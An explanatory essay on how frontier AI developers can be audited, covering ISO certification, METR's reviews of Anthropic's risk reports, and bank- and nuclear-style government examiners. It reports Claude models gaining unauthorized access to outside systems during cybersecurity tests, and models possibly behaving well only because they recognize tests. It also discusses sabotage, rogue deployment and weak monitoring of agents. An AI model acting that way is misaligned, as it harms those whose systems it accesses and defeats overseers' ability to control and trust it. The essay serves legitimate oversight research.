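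A certifier must check that the company has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. If a developer of general-purpose models ignored foreseeable misuse in its impact assessment, it would not meet the standard, and an auditor should record a nonconformity. But if the developer considered biological weapons and rated the risk as acceptable, the standard has no threshold the auditor could use to dispute that rating.

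The standard also defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. The company looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, so a missed product deadline and a mass-casualty attack could both qualify. The company must consider consequences for society, but the standard doesn't require it to treat catastrophic risks separately or spend more effort on them.

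Outsiders see very little of what the auditors found. The certifier writes a full report, with its findings and the evidence for them, but normally can't share it with others without the client's consent. A client can publish the report itself, as Microsoft does through an online portal. Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors found nothing wrong or a dozen minor nonconformities, or whether they examined any release decisions.

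If release decisions are in scope, a certificate is still useful evidence that the company has assigned responsibility for them, kept records and gone back to fix problems. A developer without those basics would struggle to manage any risk, including a catastrophic one. The certificate is much weaker evidence that the company has chosen sensible limits or that its safeguards are strong enough. Other industries provide some evidence on whether certified companies have fewer accidents.

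### Adding criteria for frontier AI

Supporters of certification can reply that other industries had the same problem and solved it by adding their own requirements to general standards. Medical device makers, for example, have their own risk management standard, ISO 14971. AI developers' safety frameworks already contain some of the material for a similar standard for frontier AI.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It also draws on safety standards, including ISO 14971. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because that standard covers how a company runs its processes as a whole, and risk management is only one part of that.

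| Question | Developers' safety frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Usually a list fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Whatever a systematic search finds, with a note of what remains unknown |
| How much risk is too much? | Capability thresholds, mostly written as scenarios | Criteria tied to likelihood and severity |
| What evidence do they rely on? | Mainly model tests; in some, early signs of danger trigger deeper tests | Several methods, including a check on existing controls |
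| What happens next? | Particular safeguards or, in some, a halt | A justified plan and a decision about the remaining risk |
| Who is responsible? | Often a named officer or committee | Top management, with a separate body for oversight |

The comparison suggests that the frameworks and the standard could each supply something the other lacks. A framework might require stronger security once a model reaches a stated level of hacking skill, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no definite rules of this kind. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into a probability of harm. They also couldn't tell whether thresholds at the same level for different dangers represent the same amount of risk. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years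 of continuous flying.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI require developers to justify their thresholds and link them to likelihood and severity. Developers would also have to state in advance which results would lead them to strengthen safeguards, withhold a release or stop development. Ziosi and colleagues also want clear rules about when a developer must involve outside experts.

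Such requirements could take effect without changes to ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers can compare a company's practice with controls beyond those in Annex A, and a certification scheme can add its own criteria. A frontier AI scheme could require every certificate to cover training, internal use and release decisions. It could also specify the dangers for which a developer must have thresholds, and make certification conditional on publishing a summary of the findings. This would deal with the most obvious gaps if the scheme's writers could agree on the thresholds.

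Standards committees may not be able to set numerical limits for frontier AI risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems and largely predate frontier AI. It also finds little stable scientific agreement about the newer risks. Aviation regulators could set a numerical limit because they had decades of flights and accidents to study. A committee setting an acceptable probability for an AI-assisted pandemic would have no comparable record, so it might only require each developer to explain its own threshold. Even that would improve on the present standard, because an auditor could challenge a missing or incoherent explanation.

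The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have written a management standard, EN 18286, with more specific requirements than ISO/IEC 42001. It covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, the bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect as a harmonized standard on October 14. A company that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide that presumption.

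However, EN 18286 won't fill the gap for frontier developers. "High-risk" in the Act refers mainly to uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose model doesn't count as high-risk just because it is powerful, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A companion standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in May.

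The European work also gives some idea of how long tailored standards take, since the first one arrived almost two years after the AI Act became law in August 2024. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which would put the next review of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2028. The European edition of March 2026 did not change the text, which Standards.ie's *NEN-EN-ISO/IEC 42001:2026 en* (2026) lists as identical to the 2023 version. ISO has also begun a project on how to implement the standard, but it is at an early stage and will produce only guidance.

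A private certification scheme could update its criteria much faster, perhaps after every serious incident, but it would have difficulty getting people to accept them. ISO/IEC 42001 is appealing partly because many countries agreed on the text. A small group writing thresholds for a handful of AI companies would have to earn the trust of buyers and regulators in some other way. If the developers wrote the criteria, the scheme would again be judging them by their own rules.

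## The case for examining the risk evidence instead of the process

A company can follow every step of a well-designed process and still release a dangerous model. If its tests were too easy, or if the model recognized them as tests and behaved unusually well, an auditor could still find complete records and conclude that the company had followed its process. Some researchers therefore want outsiders to examine the evidence about the model's risks directly.

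### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, is concerned with loss of control, the danger that AI systems will act against human wishes and people will be unable to stop them. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and companies' claims about this danger are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on an alignment benchmark, a standard set of tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but its training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

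Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence in whatever way seemed promising, and publish as much of it as they could. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could disagree with their judgment. Rival companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they seldom share in private because of social and legal obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress than its employees do, could help write safety standards. Publication would also make it easier to spot an evaluator who had been too lenient with a company.

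She accepts that investigators can't publish everything. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

Cotra counts checking compliance with safety policies among the valuable things outsiders could do. Her argument is strongest against an auditor who would declare a model safe. It is weaker against checking whether a developer followed a definite rule, such as one requiring an executive to sign off on a release. Auditors can do that now, without a mature science of loss of control, though they would learn little about the danger from it.

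### Power's argument about audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a more general argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other organizations. Auditors could rarely judge surgery or teaching directly, so they checked the organization's own systems for controlling quality. Those systems produce minutes, forms and signatures, which are easy to check, and organizations began to design their systems with the auditor in mind. In Power's account, an audit can reassure the public even when the auditor has learned very little about the work.

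If Power is right about AI developers, auditors will concentrate on whatever the company documents well, and those documents will be a poor guide to danger. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 fits the first prediction, since a certifier can confirm that a developer has written risk criteria but has no threshold for disputing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges a similar weakness in reviews of safety arguments, where reviewers can learn from documents how a company intends a safeguard to work but little about how it performs under stress.

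The second part is weaker, because an auditor can avoid much of the trap by sampling records of what people did. Equifax's patching records, for instance, would have shown what its policies didn't. Power also argued from the history of auditing and from examples, without measuring how often audits of control systems miss a serious danger. Accident inquiries are a more direct test because they can compare an organization's audits with what later went wrong.

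Reviewers of risk evidence can fall into the same habit, because a benchmark score is as easy to check as a signature.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's risk evidence, starting in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, shared internal material, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. METR broadly agreed about the level of risk but not with every part of the argument. It also warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on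 Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it again saw the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate it completely.

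METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor checking only procedure could have confirmed that the survey and the report were on file without assessing whether they supported the conclusion.

METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March to study the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company without its authorization. The statement on redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies had withheld anything important to the conclusions.

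### The October 2026 review of misalignment

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims to support the rating: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade their behavior unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if Anthropic were wrong.

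Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

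Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

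METR agreed with the rating, but the agreement was fragile. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will have to rely on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, which is the part Jurkovic and colleagues found weakest. The finding about monitoring is also a problem for Cotra's proposal, because outsiders reading the public version would have formed too favorable a view.

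### The November 2026 assessment of AI-accelerated research

How long limited capabilities will keep the risk low depends on how fast the models improve. Anthropic gave METR far more access to study this question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models.

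METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

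METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It was less sure how well the scores reflected ability on real work, and Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models. Power's worry about checking what is easy to check therefore applies here too, at least to the evidence METR could publish.

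METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. These included estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods instead of more computing power) and details of what might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it would have liked.

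Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than the one it published. That is possible, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the redacted evidence deserves, which is the situation Cotra wanted to avoid.

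The access was still useful. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the investigation seems to have changed their minds. The contrast with the four-company pilot suggests that the amount of redaction depends heavily on the subject. Rivals would gain much more from learning how a company speeds up its research than from learning how it might lose control of an agent.

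METR published a companion piece the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

METR also thought the August report had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers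 more. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

### The reply from supporters of process audits

METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all of its inside evidence. Supporters of process audits reply that a developer chooses what to test, record and show, so someone must check the organization making those choices. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance partly for this reason.

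Records can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even a careful reviewer with only the first set would have counted three incidents. A process auditor might have asked how the company decided which transcripts to search. But staff discovered the gap by preparing evidence for an outside evaluator, so the episode also supports Cotra's side.

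A lapse in one of Anthropic's safeguards better supports the process auditors. The August risk report disclosed that the company had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic then revised one of its past ratings for chemical and biological risk, ai.rud.is reports. A reviewer reading the earlier safety argument would have had little reason to suspect the gap, but an auditor testing operating effectiveness would have asked for proof that the classifier had worked throughout the period.

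An evaluator who works by invitation also has limited power to insist on a check. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety partway through the November assessment. METR disclosed this, and noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced terms that give METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

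Although METR was studying risk, several of its findings concerned governance. The gap between Anthropic's public and private wording concerns how the company reports danger to outsiders, and the early warning threshold raises the question of whether Anthropic applied its own policy correctly. The October finding on monitoring concerns both a control and how candidly the company described it. The survey answer was miscounted in a report that was not properly checked before publication. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks examining how the company monitored its internal AI agents and found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

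These findings came from studies of sabotage, misalignment and automated research, not from an examination of who approved a release or what the directors saw. METR's work shows that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, but an auditor would need the earlier drafts and interviews with the people who wrote them to learn who chose the wording and whether a colleague objected.

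## The case for government standards and government examiners

Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks partway through the November assessment, and METR could do little except disclose this to readers. A government examiner with legal powers could have insisted on it. People who favor public examination think a private auditor's position is too weak, however skilled or honest the auditor is. The company chooses the auditor, usually pays it, decides which records to show it, and often wrote the policy that serves as the audit criteria. The company can also revise an inconvenient commitment before the next audit. The public, which would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, has no say in these decisions.

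The AI auditor Anna August (2026) gives a small example in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*. A university hired August to review a chatbot that answered students' general questions. The chatbot had been opening students' personal records without needing them. The university's engineers fixed the fault but made no official record of it, because no rule required one. Outsiders know about it only because the university volunteered for an audit. August wants governments to make developers register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline and admit independent auditors to their test environments.

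### The coalition letter to the Senate

Twenty organizations and five individuals made broader demands in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They want Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also want mandatory, independent evaluation of the models and of how companies develop them, which is broad enough to include governance. Under their proposal, states would remain free to pass stricter laws.

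The signatories point to that summer's incidents involving AI agents and to several whistleblowers' accounts. They argue that voluntary commitments constrain the companies only as much as the companies allow. But they don't propose a particular limit on risk or specify who should carry out the evaluations. An independent private firm could do them under the letter's terms, as long as the law required the audit. The letter therefore supports government standards more clearly than it supports government examiners. The argument for examiners relies mostly on banking and nuclear power, where they have worked for decades.

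### Bank examiners

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as officials' power to obtain a company's private information, combined with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at every level and evaluate a new product before the bank sells it. Wills would bring AI developers under a similar system, for example by prohibiting them from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision.

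*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the same idea, explains how this works at the largest American banks. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. These examiners spent most of their time reading the banks' daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also met regularly with directors and managers, and might ask something like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

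These examiners mainly assess whether the bank has a good process for managing its risks. They study the underlying data when a question is especially important or when they suspect the bank has misled them. Much of their work is therefore a governance audit, done by public officials who stay at the bank all year. Examiners who took the same approach at an AI developer would begin with the company's risk management and might repeat a safety test whose result surprised them.

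US examiners have long rated banks from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), both overall and on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. They also give each bank a list of problems to fix. The ratings and most of the correspondence are confidential, and even the bank can't publish them. A speech from the OCC (2024), the federal agency that supervises national banks, quotes two historians who call supervision a "mostly secret process". Secrecy encourages candor and prevents a bad rating from starting a run on the bank, but it conflicts with the coalition's demand for transparent evaluations.

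Most of what supervisors tell a bank isn't legally binding, but banks usually comply because supervisors have enforcement powers. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) explains how Congress added those powers. In the 19th century the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency could close a national bank that broke the law, but it had few milder options. Closing a bank reduced the supply of credit, so the agency often tolerated violations. In 1966 Congress allowed the federal banking agencies to order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, even if the bank had broken no specific rule, and in some cases to remove the officials responsible. In 1978 it gave the agencies the power to impose fines.

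That history is relevant to proposals to let a government block an AI model. If blocking were the only remedy, an examiner who found a serious but fixable weakness would have to choose between blocking a product worth billions of dollars and doing nothing. Wills proposes a range of responses, from informal advice to required changes, delays and, in extreme cases, loss of a license.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

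The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Federal rule *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* (FindLaw) requires plants to give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation safety requirements. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The plant must also provide an office, for which the rule suggests 250 square feet, and the NRC supplies the furniture (CustomsMobile).

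According to an NRC memorandum, the agency said in 1979 that its access rule was meant to let inspectors review "work in progress". Most auditors read about a decision after the company has made it. An inspector with the same rights at an AI developer could attend the meeting where executives discuss a release and hear objections that aren't recorded in the minutes.

Since 2000, the NRC has color-coded inspection findings by their safety significance: green for very low, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. For many findings, the NRC estimates how much the problem raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of more than one in a million is white, more than one in 100,000 is yellow, and more than one in 10,000 is red. Worse findings lead to more inspections. The inspectors can't close a plant on their own authority, but the NRC can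 fine the operator, order changes, or suspend or revoke the license. It also publishes most of its inspection reports, so the public learns far more about a reactor's problems than about a bank's.

AI examiners could copy the inspectors' access much more easily than their system for grading findings. Nobody can calculate how much a missing sign-off or a faulty classifier raises the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, so an examiner would have to grade such findings by judgment. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* favors flexible supervision over fixed rules because there is no agreed measure of safety. It also considers banking the better model, partly because examiners can do most of the work remotely. British bank regulators, for example, generally don't station staff at the banks.

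### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's response

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whose company the examiners would supervise, has asked for part of this. In June 2026, he called for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation that would reach further inside the companies.

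Under the principles described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, "and/or third-party organizations they license", would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as an employee to its safety practices and risk controls. The remaining principles would slow the use of AI to build better AI and moderate the industry's overall pace.

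Amodei's main argument for legislation is that one careless company can endanger everyone even if the others behave well. He also admitted a weakness in Anthropic's long risk reports, writing in the September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Voluntary access already varies between companies. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements as a voluntary step but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. A nuclear plant's operator can't negotiate over an inspector's access in this way. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*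 (2026) also warns that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the rules and startups couldn't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument that a big lab can absorb the fixed costs, especially if it sells one family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models businesses use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a related objection to a threshold under discussion, which would apply to models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of the amount associated with the leading models.

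Sacks is right that fixed costs favor large companies. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost at least $300,000, which is trivial for Anthropic but a serious expense for a startup. Whether startups would have to pay it, though, depends on the threshold. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, and a threshold near 10²⁷ would exempt most others. A high threshold could also exempt smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too. As capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, a fixed threshold would miss more of the dangerous models.

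Amodei had answered the accusation in an earlier exchange in August, saying that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules are and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could still benefit from some of those rules, but that wouldn't make them bad for the public.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to decide in advance which models are safe. But courts act after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval his argument that regulation should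 not weaken liability and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### Staff, speed and discretion

Governments have few people who can question a frontier developer's engineers as equals, and the developers pay much more. Wills suggests that some specialists would accept a lower salary to serve the public and make real decisions. The number of examiners is less of a problem, since teams of 15 to 20 people at each of three to six companies would total between 45 and 120. Bank regulators typically charge the firms they supervise for the cost. But government examiners, like private auditors, would also need tests and standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal for regulation depended on measurement methods, thresholds and assessment organizations that mostly don't exist yet.

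Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Bank regulators face this problem with banks' use of AI. Three people familiar with the matter told The Daily Record (2026) that the technology was moving much faster than rulemaking, so regulators were expected to rely on broad principles for now. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends a similar approach for frontier developers. A law might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level and have regulators closely oversee how they do it. It might also set specific rules where that is already possible, such as rules on what developers must report. An examiner could then dispute a developer's view of what is acceptable, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can't do.

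The word "acceptable" gives examiners very little guidance. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. After Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks failed in 2023, nearly everyone blamed the supervisors, but the lack of a standard made it hard to establish what they should have done. Agencies try to make examiners more consistent by directing their work more closely, but this can discourage examiners from using the judgment that justifies having them. Tarullo concludes that supervision is prone to occasional serious failures, even under leaders who believe in it. Examiners of AI developers might do worse, because banks at least have numerical rules on capital and liquidity.

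Wide discretion also makes the rules less predictable for companies and raises the risk of biased decisions. An agency that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for hackers.

### Capture of the examiners

"Regulatory capture" can also mean that officials become too lenient toward the companies they oversee. An examiner may hope for a job at the company, and the cultural capture that Lilian Edwards fears for evaluators inside Anthropic could affect public employees too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says that regulators may also depend on the industry for expertise, which could bias the rules in its favor. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that supervision makes capture worse, because examiners have so much discretion and contact with the firm.

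A private auditor working inside a developer faces the same pressures and also risks losing the developer as a client, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner over an unwelcome finding. This is probably the best argument for having public employees do the examining.

But the government can weaken its own examiners. Tarullo cites reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent, and expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders favor a light touch. CBS News reports in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that Sacks thought fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Officials who shared that view might rarely use a power to block training, even if Congress granted it.

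### Licensing private auditors

Amodei's wording would allow a compromise in which the government sets the standards and licenses private organizations to do much of the work. Similarly, in the securities industry, a private body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority watches for market manipulation and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. *From Principles to Rules* also proposes a mixture, with regulators overseeing developers while independent third parties test the models and conduct governance audits to verify the developers' main claims.

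Licensed auditors could pay market salaries and expand faster than a government agency. If an auditor was careless or too lenient, the government could withdraw its license. The regulator would need fewer specialists, but still enough to recognize a bad audit. It would also need legal access to the developer's records, because otherwise it could check only what the developer had chosen to show the auditor.

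The compromise leaves open who chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator could assign auditors and collect the fees itself, so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, proposes weaker safeguards. Evaluators would have full editorial control, no significant other business with frontier companies and no payment that depended on their findings. A license could make those conditions binding, but an auditor paid a flat fee by the developer would meet them and could still lose the contract for being too strict.

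## How auditors use interviews, walkthroughs and documents to reconstruct decisions

Private and government auditors usually arrive months after a decision and have to work out how people made it. An approval form may show that a manager agreed, but not what the manager had read or who had objected. Auditors therefore collect several kinds of evidence about the same event and compare them.

Suppose a developer uses a filter to block detailed answers about dangerous biology but exempts some research customers. Company policy requires the head of safeguards to approve each exemption in writing before it takes effect. An auditor wants to know how one biotechnology firm got its exemption in March.

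### Planning and document requests

Under the fourth edition of ISO's auditing guidelines, published in May 2026, auditors do a lot of work before the first interview. They contact the company, determine whether the audit is feasible, review documents, write a plan and divide the work among the team. If the company won't let anyone speak to the safeguards team, the auditors need to find out at this stage.

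The plan also has to define the scope. According to ISO, the scope generally includes the activities, units, locations and time period under audit, and a location can be virtual (an online environment where people work). Staff at AI developers discuss a great deal in chat channels, so the scope should name those channels. Otherwise the company could argue that they fall outside the audit.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might need into four types. In the biology example, structural information would include the exemption policy and the organization chart, and procedural information would describe the approval system's design. Operational information would include interviews and incident records, and technical information would include the log showing when the filter stopped working for this customer.

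Document requests should be specific. If the auditor asks for "everything relevant to the exemption", the company decides what is relevant. The auditor should instead ask for all messages sent in named channels between February 1 and March 31 that mention the customer, and for original files with their version histories instead of printouts. Before telling staff which decisions the audit will examine, the auditor should also ask the company to suspend routine deletion.

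### Following the decision through the company

In a walkthrough, the auditor would start with the customer's first request and follow it to the engineer who turned off the filter. At each step, the person who did the work would show the auditor how they did it, using the same forms and software as in March. The auditor would ask what happens when the approver is on vacation or a customer is in a hurry. The answers often reveal steps that aren't in the policy, such as a phone call from the sales team.

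What an auditor can find also depends on which records they start with. An auditor who starts with the approval forms can check whether engineers carried out each approval correctly, but won't find exemptions that nobody approved. To find those, the auditor has to start with the log of customers who have no filter and look for the matching forms.

Auditors can also watch people work, for example by sitting in on the weekly meeting about exemptions. They may see that the safeguards team raises objections freely, or that everybody waits for the head of sales to speak. But people are more careful when an auditor is in the room, and auditors can infer little about other meetings from one good one.

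A stronger test is to repeat the control. The auditor applies the policy to the information that the head of safeguards had in March and checks whether the result is the same. If it differs, the head of safeguards should be able to explain why, though the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. The auditor can also send the same harmless test question from an exempt account and an ordinary one, to confirm that the filter works for customers who aren't exempt.

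Auditors use walkthroughs and documents as well as interviews because asking people is not enough. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's rules, an auditor can't conclude that a financial control works just because employees say so.

### Making interviews informative

The auditor should choose whom to interview, because managers would probably pick articulate people who like the process. For the biology exemption, the list might include the head of safeguards, the analyst who prepared the form, the engineer who changed the setting and the salesperson who promised the customer a date. Someone who has left the team would also be useful. Senior staff are more likely to know the reasons for a decision, while junior staff are more likely to know the order of events.

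Auditors should take each person's account separately, ideally within a day or two of the others. Colleagues who discuss an event pick up details from each other and may later be unable to tell which details they remember themselves.

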